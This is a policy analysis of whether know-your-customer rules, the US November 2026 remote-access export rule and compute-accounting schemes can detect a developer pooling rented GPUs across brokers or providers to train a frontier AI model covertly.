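The clearest precedent for using rentals to get around a restriction comes from Southeast Asia. US export controls barred companies based in China from buying the most advanced AI chips but appeared to let them rent time on the same chips elsewhere. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of these chips, as data centres in the region sold computing time to Chinese customers. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department responded with a rule on remote access.

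This trade shows up in the import figures because the chips had to cross a border before anyone could rent them, but the figures reveal little about how customers used the chips. They would be the same whether a Chinese developer rented one large cluster in Malaysia or combined ten small ones. National Law Review describes a general practice without naming customers or sites, and says some of the chips may have gone on to China illegally. The evidence establishes that customers rented chips from abroad on a large scale, but it does not establish that they pooled them.

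The American rule applies when a data centre gives covered companies, mainly Chinese ones, access to more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to 758 H100s. To account for split capacity, it adds together linked data centres, including those with only a digital link. At the speed assumed earlier, a customer just under the limit could still reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 13 months.

Other known rentals through intermediaries involve single clusters. The hyperscaler deals that SemiAnalysis tracks are large commercial contracts for one cluster each. SF Compute began as an AI developer that bought too large a cluster and had to sublet it to survive. It divided one block of chips among many customers, which is the opposite of pooling.

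Prime Intellect comes closest to this kind of broker. It sells access to chips from many clouds and has trained a model, INTELLECT-1, across scattered sites. But INTELLECT-1 was a public project far below the EU's training-compute threshold, and so was Covenant-72B.

None of these accounts describes a covert pooled run at frontier scale. That is weak evidence that nobody has attempted one, because the accounts cover prices, export law and the writers' own products, and were written without access to the customer records that might reveal such a run.

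## Would know-your-customer rules see through a broker?

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule reveals the developer behind a broker only if it requires someone to find out who uses the machines. If the rule covers only the account holder, the cloud company learns little more than the broker's name. Checking who owns the broker doesn't help much, because a developer can be a broker's biggest customer without owning any of it.

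Most American proposals since 2023 have dealt mainly with account holders and their owners. An export control that took effect on 19 November 2026 also covers the customer's customer, but only where the computing power ends up with companies from China and other listed countries. It has no clear way of adding up what one developer rents from several unconnected cloud companies.

### A rule borrowed from banking

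In a 2023 paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to verify who their customers are, much as banks must. The requirement would apply above a set amount of compute, and the government would adjust that threshold over time so that it covered only frontier developers. Cloud companies would also keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim thought this more precise than restricting chip sales, because a cloud company can limit how much compute a customer gets and cut off access at any time, whereas a government can't easily recall a chip after export.

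*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim, Egan and several others, gives cloud companies four roles. As securers, they protect models and infrastructure from theft and attack. As record keepers, they hold information about large customers that a government may need. As verifiers, they check what customers are doing, and as enforcers, they restrict or withdraw service when a customer breaks the rules.

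With a broker involved, no single company can easily do all of this. The operator of the machines knows which chips ran and for how long, but the broker has the user's name. The operator can switch off a machine, but cutting off the broker's whole account would also cut off all the broker's other users. One remedy is to treat anyone who sells access to compute as a provider, with the same duties as the company that owns the chips.

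Banks have a similar problem when they hold accounts for other banks. They see payments by people they have never met, so they have to judge how well the other bank checks its clients. The US Commerce Department took much the same approach to resellers of cloud services.

### Commerce's proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign users and report certain AI training, as lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine explained on a blog hosted by NYU. The companies would also have had to verify a customer's owners, meaning anyone who held at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. A foreign reseller of American cloud services would have needed its own programme for verifying identities, and the American company would have had to make sure that the reseller had one.

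This would have helped with a foreign broker. The American company might still have known only the broker, but the broker would have had to identify its users, so an investigator would have known whom to ask about them.

The proposed identity check applied to foreign customers however little they rented. A foreign developer with accounts at ten American cloud companies would have had to identify itself to each one, but nobody would have had to compare the ten files. The separate duty to report training covered only very large runs on very large clusters. The proposal did not cover American customers.

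Commerce took comments until April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final rule. It could perhaps still finalize the identity checks, which were based on an order President Trump signed in January 2021. It would probably need a new legal basis for the training reports, because they were based on Executive Order 14110, which Trump has since revoked.

### Cluster operators in California

California's SB 1047 would have covered customers of any nationality. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. It would have imposed duties on anyone operating a large computing cluster when a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, defined as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train.

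The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, and means and source of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would also have had to log the internet addresses from which the customer managed the machines, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly.

Questions about purpose and payment might have exposed a broker with a single client, because the broker would have needed to explain such a large purchase and the source of the money. But a broker could have truthfully given resale as its purpose, and the bill did not explicitly require the operator to identify the broker's customers.

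The bill's definition of a cluster was very close to the one in Executive Order 14110, including the theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, so it too could have missed a cluster big enough for a 10^26-operation run in 90 days. California's later law, SB 53, has no equivalent provisions for cluster operators.

### The export rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, advised in 2009 that these controls did not cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud. It repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That advice allowed the rental trade in Southeast Asia. BIS (2026) presented its new rule as a way to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

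In form, the rule still regulates hardware. Section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips and servers when the supplier knows that they are destined for a data centre that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP (the export-control measure of chip speed) in total. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Lawyers disagree about how many countries are on the list. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24 besides Macau, while Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number at 22.

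A data centre may need a licence long after its chips arrive. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer, even if the equipment stays in the same building with the same operator. Whoever has the equipment must then obtain the licence, even if they had no part in importing it. The rule has no general exemption for existing customers. To continue, a data centre that was already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, not just apply for one.

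BIS also claims that an older control already applied to some of this trade. Section 744.23, which dates from 2023, requires a licence for chips exported on behalf of a covered company. BIS now reads this as including chips for a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. It encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. But a customer's share of one data centre is a poor measure of a pooled run, because 3,250 H100s in a cluster of 24,000 are under 14% of the total and still enough for a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days.

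### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives the figure of roughly 15,800. Dividing the limit by 16 therefore converts it into an ordinary speed:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16} \times 10^{12} = 7.5 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP per second}$$

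That is less than a hundredth of the 10^20 in the American and Californian definitions of a cluster. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, 334 B200s or four racks of Nvidia's GB300 system would exceed the limit. The previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, more than twice this limit.

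At 40% of peak speed, capacity right at the limit performs about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Over time this adds up as follows:

| Time at the limit | Compute in 16-bit arithmetic | Share of the EU's 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 23% |
| One year | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 95% |
| 18 months | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 142% |

An H100 has the same TPP in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, because it does twice as many operations per second with half as many bits in each. A developer that trained in 8-bit at the same efficiency could therefore reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over six months without exceeding the export limit.

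A customer can exceed one kind of threshold while staying under the other. A covered company that rents 2,000 H100s for one week far exceeds the export limit, since the rule apparently sets no minimum period, but it gets less than 5% of the compute needed for a 10^25 FLOP run. Another covered company could complete such a run by renting 700 H100s for 18 months, without exceeding the limit.

A capacity limit suits an export control because the supplier has to decide whether it needs a licence before anybody has used the chips. At that point it can count the chips but can't know how many hours of training they will do. The limit also slows any training run on licence-free capacity. A regulator that wants to know who has passed 10^25 FLOP would also need to know how many hours the chips were used.

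### Who has to know what

BIS's general guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, covers every kind of export. Under it, a supplier first decides whether a transaction raises "red flags". A supplier that sees none may ordinarily rely on what the customer has told it. The new rule is much stricter about data centres.

A chip supplier must now obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. These checks must establish whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls the data centre's customers. According to the preamble, as quoted in National Law Review, BIS included ownership to keep companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data centre won't or can't supply enough information, that is a red flag. If the supplier goes ahead without resolving it, the rule presumes that the supplier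 knew about the prohibited use.

That presumption is the part of the rule most useful against an opaque broker. Suppose a data centre in Europe leases 3,250 H100s to a broker that refuses to name its client. The lease covers about 51 million TPP, more than four times the limit. The data centre can show that the broker is Dutch and has Dutch owners, but it can't show who receives the computing power, so it arguably can't verify that it complies. That gives its chip supplier a reason to hold back the next delivery, and gives the data centre a reason to press the broker for the client's name.

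The preamble supports this reading. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it extends the licence requirement to cases where the data centre's direct customer is from an unlisted country but trains AI models for a covered company, helps train them, or provides them to one. A note in National Law Review (2026) likewise concludes that the rule covers access through an intermediary. Katten says an "opaque reseller or broker arrangement" could bring a data centre in an allied country within the rule.

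The rule specifies what the supplier must learn about the data centre's customers and their owners, but it is less clear how far down the chain anyone has to look. A broker's customers may also be brokers, and lawyers infer the duty to investigate them from the breadth of the rule. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that data centres will need new clauses in their customer contracts, and that customers may need them in contracts with their own clients. Katten recommends that data centres prohibit resale to covered companies and reserve the right to audit a customer or terminate its contract. A data centre can add these terms fairly easily for a new customer, but an existing customer's contract may not cover resale.

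Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" also includes awareness of a high probability, so an operator can't protect itself just by avoiding proof. But the explicit presumption arises when a supplier has to decide whether to ship. If a data centre already has all the chips it needs, no supplier is waiting for answers before it ships, and BIS would have to show that the operator itself knew or strongly suspected who the user was.

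A third problem is that customers can lie. Checks on names, owners and intended uses catch careless customers and raise the risk for dishonest ones, but a convincing fake client would satisfy a compliance department that only reviews documents. The rule has been in force for only a few weeks, so there is no enforcement record to show how often this happens. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) warns that intermediaries may hide who ends up with the computing power, particularly where many customers share machines and their work moves between sites.

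BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) covers licences for certain chips going to China and Macau. It puts a similar duty on the recipient, who must use KYC checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

### Linked data centres

The rule adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, which it defines as facilities that use networking infrastructure to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole".

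Suppose a Chinese company rents 300 H100s at each of three sites, or about 4.7 million TPP per site. If one cloud company runs the three sites as a single system, the combined 14.2 million TPP counts and the rule applies. If three unrelated companies own the sites and only the customer's training software connects them, it is unclear whether the rule applies, and none of the lawyers' notes settles the question.

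Arguably, the data centres should be counted together, because the definition concerns what the connection does. Low-communication training makes separate sites work on one job from the same weights, which is a form of replicating data. A rule against circumvention would also be less effective if customers could link data centres freely but operators could not.

The case against seems stronger. Unrelated cloud companies don't share resources or balance workloads just because they have a tenant in common. Every data centre has an internet connection, so if a customer's own traffic were enough, almost any two sites in the world could count as linked. Katten's summary of the test has "or" before "replicate data", which would make copied weights sufficient. But the definition that Legal 500 quotes has "and", so all three features probably have to be present.

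Even under a broad reading, the licence requirement may not apply, because it depends on what the supplier or operator knows. Each of the three operators sees 300 H100s and has no reason to know about the other 600, so only the customer can calculate the total.

A broker that sells capacity at all three sites through one system and moves jobs between them is sharing resources and balancing workloads in the ordinary sense of the words. It also knows the total across the sites. The definition refers to facilities and networking infrastructure, so the broker could argue that its software is neither. Even so, a pooled run through one broker seems more likely to fall under this rule than one that a developer assembles for itself.

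According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule also doesn't clearly say whether operators must add together the access they give to unrelated covered companies. Katten advises its clients to keep a total for each customer group across linked sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the capacity serving covered companies from the rest, which would at least make that capacity easier to measure.

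### One broker or several providers

The table applies the four schemes to the arrangements that matter most here. It assumes that everyone obeys the rules and gives true answers.

| Scheme | Broker with one hidden developer | Broker with many unrelated users | One developer, several unconnected providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal | Identifies the broker, and the developer if brokers count as providers | The broker's total may trigger checks | Each provider may see too little to act |
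| Commerce's 2024 proposal | A foreign developer must identify itself to the broker | Foreign users must identify themselves to the broker | A foreign developer must identify itself to each provider, but nobody adds up the leases |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Operator records the broker's identity, purpose and source of payment | The broker's total may trigger checks, even if no user trains a large model | Each provider's share may be too small |
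| Export rule (in force) | Covers a developer from a listed country above the limit, if the supplier or operator knows or the rule presumes that it knows | Counts only users from listed countries, perhaps together | Probably counts each provider separately |

The entries for the 2024 proposal assume that the broker is either American, and therefore a provider itself, or a foreign reseller of an American company's services.

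A rule based on account size would also treat a reseller that rents 5,000 H100s for several hundred small businesses as a possible frontier developer. The operator can resolve this only by learning about the users. Under the export rule, it has to know which of them are covered companies. If covered companies have 10% of the chips, they use 7.9 million TPP between them and the operator needs no licence. If they have 20%, the total is 15.8 million, and the need for a licence depends on whether the rule adds separate customers together.

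The middle column is hard to put into practice because a reseller would have to disclose its customer list to a cloud company that may be competing for the same customers, or persuade the cloud company to trust its checks. An independent auditor could confirm how much capacity went to covered companies without revealing their names, but someone would have to pay for the audit and regulators would have to accept it.

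If a developer goes directly to several providers, the result depends heavily on the size of the run. If ten providers split a 90-day run at 10^25 FLOP equally, each would supply about 325 H100s, less than half the export limit. At 10^26 FLOP, each would supply about 3,250, more than four times the limit. The rule could then apply at all ten sites without anyone having to link them, provided that the developer was a covered company and the sites were outside the United States.

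### Capacity and customers outside the rule

Section 744.24 refers to data centres worldwide, but it regulates exports and transfers in foreign countries, so National Law Review concludes that it doesn't cover chips installed in the United States. A Chinese company could apparently rent a large cluster in Texas without a licence, while the same lease in Malaysia would require one. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have filled part of this gap, because it covered foreign customers of American cloud companies.

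The rule does not limit how much computing developers from unlisted countries can rent. An American, Indian or French company that assembled a 10^25 FLOP run through a broker would not trigger the licence requirement, unless it was training the model for a covered company or providing it to one. The data centre operator might have a record of the developer's name after checking that it was not Chinese, but the rule would not require the operator to tell anyone how much computing the developer had used. The rule would directly give European regulators very little, because their threshold applies to any developer that places models on the EU market, whatever its country.

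There is an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, but it doesn't cover any system designed or used to generate new content. The exemption therefore depends on somebody being able to tell these kinds of work apart on a rented machine. The supplier has to report to BIS who the customer is, how much capacity it gets and what checks were made.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, but the supplier must then send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. These reports should give BIS a better record of where the chips are in those five countries, but they will not show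 who rents them afterwards.

The rule may also change or fail. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which took effect immediately but is open to public comment until 19 January 2027. Its legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it explicit power over foreign access to chips through the cloud, but the bill had not become law when the rule was issued. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes the awkwardness of asking Congress for a power and then acting without it, and doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS can reply that it is regulating the transfer of chips, as it always has, but that argument is weaker for a machine that has been in place for two years than for a new shipment.

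### Splitting under a published limit

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, has objected that a published threshold invites customers to split their workloads to stay under it. The export rule's threshold is easy to convert into a number of chips, and cloud companies' lawyers have now done so.

The usual reply is that a rule can require operators to identify the end user, not just the customer named in the contract. A company gains little by dividing its leases among subsidiaries if the operator has to find the ultimate parent and add up the group's use, or by dividing them among brokers if each broker has to name its client to the same operator. The November rule requires a reasonable amount of this, at least on paper, and its drafters clearly expected companies to restructure and use intermediaries.

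But this reply works only if one party can see all the leases. When a developer uses several unconnected providers, each may identify it correctly, trace its owners, confirm that it is the end user and still find that its usage is below the limit. More thorough identity checks at each provider would not change that.

A lower limit would not solve the problem by itself either. Halving it to 6 million TPP would cover customers with as few as 379 H100s, and many more ordinary businesses would need checks. A developer determined to stay below the limit would need about twice as many providers. That would be difficult while blocks of chips are scarce, because each extra provider takes time and adds more people who might ask questions, but it would get easier if chips became plentiful.

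Deliberate splitting can still be illegal, because American export regulations prohibit any action taken with intent to evade them. This prohibition deters a company with assets or staff within reach of American courts, and it gives prosecutors a charge to bring if they learn about the other leases.

An identity check with no minimum size, such as Commerce proposed in 2024, answers Ball's objection better than lowering the limit does, because developers would have no limit to stay under. Governments could require the check of every provider and broker and keep the heavier duties for large customers. The developer in the last column of the table would then appear under its own name in every provider's files, but no provider would know its total usage unless the providers or a regulator combined their records.

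## Can compute accounting add the pieces together?

Compute accounting could reveal a pooled run if one organisation received chip-hour records from every provider and knew which records belonged to the same developer. Providers already have most of the numbers, because they bill by the GPU-hour. It is harder to get them all to report those numbers to one place and identify each customer in the same way.

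### From an invoice to a register

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, compute accounting means estimating how much computation a customer uses on a particular cluster. A provider can multiply the chips' peak speed by the rental time and an assumed rate of use, or it can measure what the chips actually do. The first method is simpler and needs only billing records. *Governing Through the Cloud* rates these records as very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter, whereas customers can fake much of the information that identifies them, so the records are more reliable evidence of usage than of identity.

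An invoice also doesn't show what the chips were doing. A customer who used 700,000 GPU-hours might have trained one model, trained twenty small ones or run a chatbot, so the total is only an upper limit on any single training run. And the invoice comes from the provider, which may own a stake in the customer and profit from its success.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "compute accounting" for a more demanding process, in which an inspector measures all the use of a set of chips and checks that declared, verified activities explain nearly all of it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the data centre's operator has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run. Both reports are about treaties between governments that may try to cheat, but the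 same arithmetic applies to companies.

Suppose a provider keeps 4,000 H100s busy for 90 days, or 8.6 million GPU-hours. A 10^25 FLOP run takes about 7 million GPU-hours in a single cluster. If the provider can show that 1.7 million GPU-hours went to other work, nobody can have completed such a run there in that time. But to rule out a tenth of such a run, it has to account for 7.9 million GPU-hours, or 92% of the total. If ten providers of this size each left 8% unexplained, the unexplained hours would together be enough for a complete run.

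A regulator therefore has to add up the unexplained hours across all sites instead of clearing each site separately. Baker and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, in which two small violations of different kinds combine into a large one. They suggest leaving a margin, for example by halving the thresholds.

This kind of accounting works even if a developer rents chips through many accounts under different names. If the regulator can match almost every chip-hour in the market to verified work, little capacity is left for a hidden run. But the regulator then has to verify almost all the work in the market, including that of thousands of customers who have done nothing wrong.

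The explanations also need checking, since a developer could declare each piece of a pooled run as a small, separate project. Under one proposed check, the operator keeps the code, training data and saved copies of the model, and an inspector reruns a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. If the model had received updates from another site, the inspector should be unable to reproduce its changes without them.

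Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group can serve a text model but can't exchange training updates with the others. The operator then wouldn't have to explain what those chips were doing. Low-communication training makes it harder to choose a safe limit for those connections.

### Explaining the hours

A chip's rate of computation is hard to infer from outside. Baker and colleagues report that it can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of the theoretical maximum, depending on the work and the software. They describe three ways of comparing measured use with declared use:

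| What the inspector measures | How declared work counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hours for which the chips are active | The inspector converts declared operations into hours, assuming efficient software | An honest but inefficient operator can't explain all its hours |
| Operations performed, estimated from power draw and similar readings | The inspector compares them with declared operations, allowing for some repetition | Power draw has no simple relationship to operations |
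| Hours for which the chips are active | Hours count if the chips' power or traffic pattern matches verified work | Somebody might imitate the pattern |

For example, suppose an honest developer declares a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP that took 1.4 million H100 GPU-hours at 40% of peak speed. An inspector who assumes that good software reaches 50% will account for only 1.1 million hours, leaving a fifth of the time unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest using efficiency figures that operators can achieve in practice and helping inefficient operators to improve.

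Another gap arises because training software often recalculates intermediate results to save memory, so the chips perform more operations than the model strictly needs. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could hide prohibited work in that difference.

Counting the active hours is easier. An inspector could install an electricity meter on the supply to each server and protect the meters with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Chips also suit this kind of accounting better than other things AI developers need, because they are specialised and take up a lot of space. Datasets and algorithms are easy to store, and electricity has many other uses.

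Accounting for every known chip still misses chips the regulator doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues therefore want owners to declare large scattered collections of chips as well as large clusters. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, about two ordinary servers, which would bring every block in any plausible pooled run into the register.

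Scher and Thiergart think operators could start keeping detailed registers of chip use within a year, but expect most of the tools for verifying the entries to take years to develop. For now, a regulator's register would consist mainly of the operators' own statements.

### Adding up one customer's leases

Seferis and Fist propose a method that providers could introduce sooner, because it relies mostly on records they already keep. Algorithm 1 labels individual workloads, and Algorithm 2 adds up one customer's workloads.

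Algorithm 1 has three thresholds: C for total operations, R for operations per second and B for the bandwidth between machines. It runs as follows:

1. The provider looks up the customer's identity and asks what the workload is for.
2. If the customer declares it as training, the provider labels it "training" and stops.
3. Otherwise, the provider calculates the theoretical number of operations from the hardware and the rental time. It also notes the duration and the bandwidth between machines.
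4. If the total reaches C, the total divided by the duration reaches R, and the bandwidth reaches B, the label is "training".
5. If the workload reaches only one or two of the thresholds, the label is "potentially training".
6. If it reaches none, the label is "non-training".

Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at 10^24 here for a legal limit of 10^26 operations, because the workload may be one piece of something larger. They argue that disguising a workload can't defeat these tests, since a customer can add fake activity to a training run but can't remove the computation the run needs.

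In Algorithm 2, C is the full legal limit. There is also a new threshold, D, for the amount of data that two workloads exchange. The steps are:

1. The provider takes one customer ID and a list of that customer's workloads, and finds the earliest start and the latest end.
2. For every time interval within that period, it selects the workloads that Algorithm 1 labelled "potentially training".
3. It finds the sets of workloads that follow one another in time and adds up their operations and durations. If the combined total reaches C or the combined speed reaches R, it marks the customer for inspection.
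4. It finds workloads that run at the same time and exchange more than D, adds up their operations and applies the same two tests.
5. It combines the sequential and parallel workloads and tests them again.
6. If no interval triggers a test, the customer counts as benign.

A provider would have to correct a few details before using this. Step 2 leaves out workloads with the stronger label "training", presumably by mistake. The list also includes only workloads that are running or booked, so a provider that followed it literally would drop each lease when it ended and never see a long sequence of leases. The provider would need to keep finished leases on the list, probably for at least 18 months.

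The provider should use a lower speed threshold, R, in Algorithm 1 than in Algorithm 2, as it does with C. Seferis and Fist use the same R in both because they treat speed as not adding up across workloads. That is true of leases that run one after another, but ten clusters working at once are ten times as fast as one.

### Five assumptions

The method depends on five assumptions, which hold to different degrees:

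| Assumption | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training | Reasonable for the largest runs, but doubtful for a 10^25 FLOP run, which needs only a few thousand H100s |
| Providers can record hardware, duration, network traffic and chip activity without seeing a customer's code or data | Billing and cluster data exist, but only some providers collect detailed data on each chip |
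| Providers can identify their customers | They usually know the account holder, but may not know who uses a broker's machines |
| Providers can report large workloads and their owners to each other or to a central body | Largely missing |
| Developers want to finish training within about 18 months | Plausible while the state of the art keeps advancing |

Seferis and Fist argue from these assumptions that detection is probably feasible. They report no field test and no error rates from real or simulated leases.

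Their last assumption also defines success. They consider the method effective if a developer staying below its thresholds would need three years or more to finish a frontier run, by which time the model would be out of date. They don't claim the method makes a secret run impossible.

The assumption about identity may become more realistic. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects that American cloud providers will have to verify their end users as well as their buyers if Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act and regulators use it. Each provider would still have its own list of users.

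### Sixty leases

Suppose somebody takes out sixty leases, each for 1,000 H100s for 20 days, and runs them twelve at a time in five consecutive rounds. That gives 12,000 chips for 100 days, about the length of a typical frontier run. Each lease supplies 480,000 GPU-hours, and together they supply 28.8 million, which would cost about $113 million at the median on-demand price.

| | One lease | Sixty leases |
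|---|---|---|
| Operations at theoretical peak | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Operations at 40% of peak | 6.8 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^25 |

Laws count the operations a developer actually uses, so a single training run on all sixty leases would use four times the EU threshold but stay below California's 10^26. Algorithm 2 counts theoretical operations and would treat the same leases as a 10^26 run. Counting this way makes it less likely to miss a run but more likely to raise a false alarm.

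Under Algorithm 1, every lease counts as at least "potentially training", because each exceeds 10^24 theoretical operations. What happens next depends on whose name is on the leases:

| Who holds the leases | What Algorithm 2 adds up | Result | What an inspector still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer, at one provider | All sixty, if the parallel leases exchange enough data | Inspection from the first day | The customer's explanation |
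| A broker, for sixty unrelated users | Successive leases in the broker's name, whoever uses them | Probable inspection, although no large run exists | The broker's list of users |
| One customer, at twelve providers that do not share records | Five leases at each provider, or 8.6 × 10^24 operations at peak | Each provider may inspect a medium-sized customer, but none sees the total | The records of the other eleven providers |
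| One customer, at twelve providers that share records under one ID | All sixty, if somebody can match the data exchanges | Inspection from the first day | The customer's explanation |

A simpler test is for the provider to add up everything a single customer rents from it, whether or not the clusters exchange data. The provider would then see 12,000 H100s in one account and could ask what they were for. But it would also have to question large companies that use separate clusters for unrelated products.

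The broker's sixty users produce the opposite error, because Algorithm 2 adds together successive leases in the same account even when they belong to different people. A busy broker might be under inspection permanently, and the alarm would look the same if one of its users did have a hidden run. If the broker reported a separate ID for each user, the provider could add up each user's leases separately. A broker that places one user's work with several providers already has part of the total that a regulator would want.

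The reporting assumption matters because without it, the twelve providers could all follow both algorithms correctly and still find only twelve medium-sized projects, each at less than a tenth of the 10^26 limit.

*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that the number of providers needed discourages developers from splitting a run. It assumes that the reporting threshold is slightly above the size of current models and that the next generation needs about ten times as much compute. By its estimate, a developer would then need more than ten capable providers to stay under the threshold at each one. However, this deters only runs far above the threshold. A run just above 10^25 FLOP can be split between two providers so that each sees less than 10^25. If providers reported from 1% of the legal limit, as the 10^24 figure in Algorithm 1 implies, a developer would need more than a hundred of them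 to keep a run just above that limit unreported.

### A threshold of about 900 chips

Seferis and Fist want R to be low enough that a developer who stays below it needs three to four years to train a frontier model. For 10^26 operations and the middle of that range, this gives:

$$R = \frac{10^{26}\ \text{operations}}{3.5\ \text{years}} \approx 9 \times 10^{17}\ \text{operations per second}$$

That is the theoretical peak of about 900 H100s. The figure is about 1,070 for three years and 800 for four, so a lease of 1,000 H100s passes or fails the speed test depending on which period the regulator chooses. About 400 B200s would match the 900 H100s.

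The test on total operations almost never matters, because R is set so that a customer below it needs at least three years to reach C. Anyone who reaches C sooner has already exceeded R. Within the 18 months that a developer is assumed to be willing to wait, Algorithm 2 amounts to a rule that providers should inspect any customer that has about 900 or more H100s and might be training.

Such a rule would cover many customers who have nothing to do with frontier training. Renting 900 H100s costs about $2.6 million a month at the median on-demand price, which a successful software company or a large research institute could afford. Speed alone is enough for the label "potentially training", so a company that only serves a popular chatbot would qualify. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections because few companies can pay for frontier training, but many more can pay for 900 chips. There seems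 to be no published count of them.

If the regulator used the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, R would fall to about 90 H100s, or eleven ordinary servers. Even a buyer looking for 16 to 32 machines, a typical lot in the Chinese quotations, would exceed it. The regulator might then spend more time on inspections than on the runs it was looking for.

The US export rule, with its limit of about 758 H100s, already requires checks at a similar scale. But those checks concern nationality and ownership, which a company can usually prove with documents. Showing that a training run isn't part of a larger one takes more work.

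Providers could avoid some of the false alarms by recognising what the machines are doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that the defence against compute structuring fails if providers can't recognise training on their own chips. Their classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of other workloads as training. At that rate, a provider could clear most customers who only serve models, but not a customer who is training a small one. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error is reported to a regulator.

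An inspector can start by asking a customer what it trained. Suppose the customer with one lease of 1,000 H100s says it trained a model with 10 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP for that training, close to the 6.8 × 10^23 that the chips could supply in 20 days at 40% of peak. If the customer is telling the truth, the declared project accounts for nearly all of that time.

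Baker and colleagues suggest escalating gradually if the numbers do not fit. The inspector could ask for clarification, then investigate the site or company more closely, and then use more intrusive checks, temporarily shutting down the machines only in extreme cases. A few emails would then resolve most false alarms, although a customer with a confidential project might object even to those emails.

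### When the pieces barely communicate

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that step 4 of their Algorithm 2 will not connect separate workloads if they can train one model while exchanging almost no data. They mention the possibility of training the parts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combining them afterwards. Detection gets even harder if the separate workloads can be small.

They thought this unlikely to work at frontier scale. Even if traffic fell by a factor of 1,000, they argued, training a frontier model would still involve sending large amounts of data at regular intervals, and a workload that looks like training but communicates with the outside world is suspicious in itself. The experiments they cited date from 2023 and 2024 and used models of up to one billion parameters on four servers. Low-communication training has since worked for Covenant-72B, a model more than seventy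 times that size.

Replicas still exchange data under low-communication methods, but a regulator should set D based on the latest published methods, not ordinary training. In ordinary training of a 100-billion-parameter model, each replica would send about 47 million gigabytes over 235,000 steps. Low-communication methods can reduce that more than a thousandfold, to amounts that businesses with no training run also send. As D falls, step 4 connects more unrelated workloads.

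The test also requires somebody to know that two workloads are exchanging data. A provider can see both ends of a connection between its own clusters, but only one end of a connection to another provider's. If the replicas communicate through a central synchroniser, as in Google's design, there may be no direct connection between them. Rahman notes that encryption leaves only the volume and route of the traffic to analyse, and says the problem appears to favour the evader.

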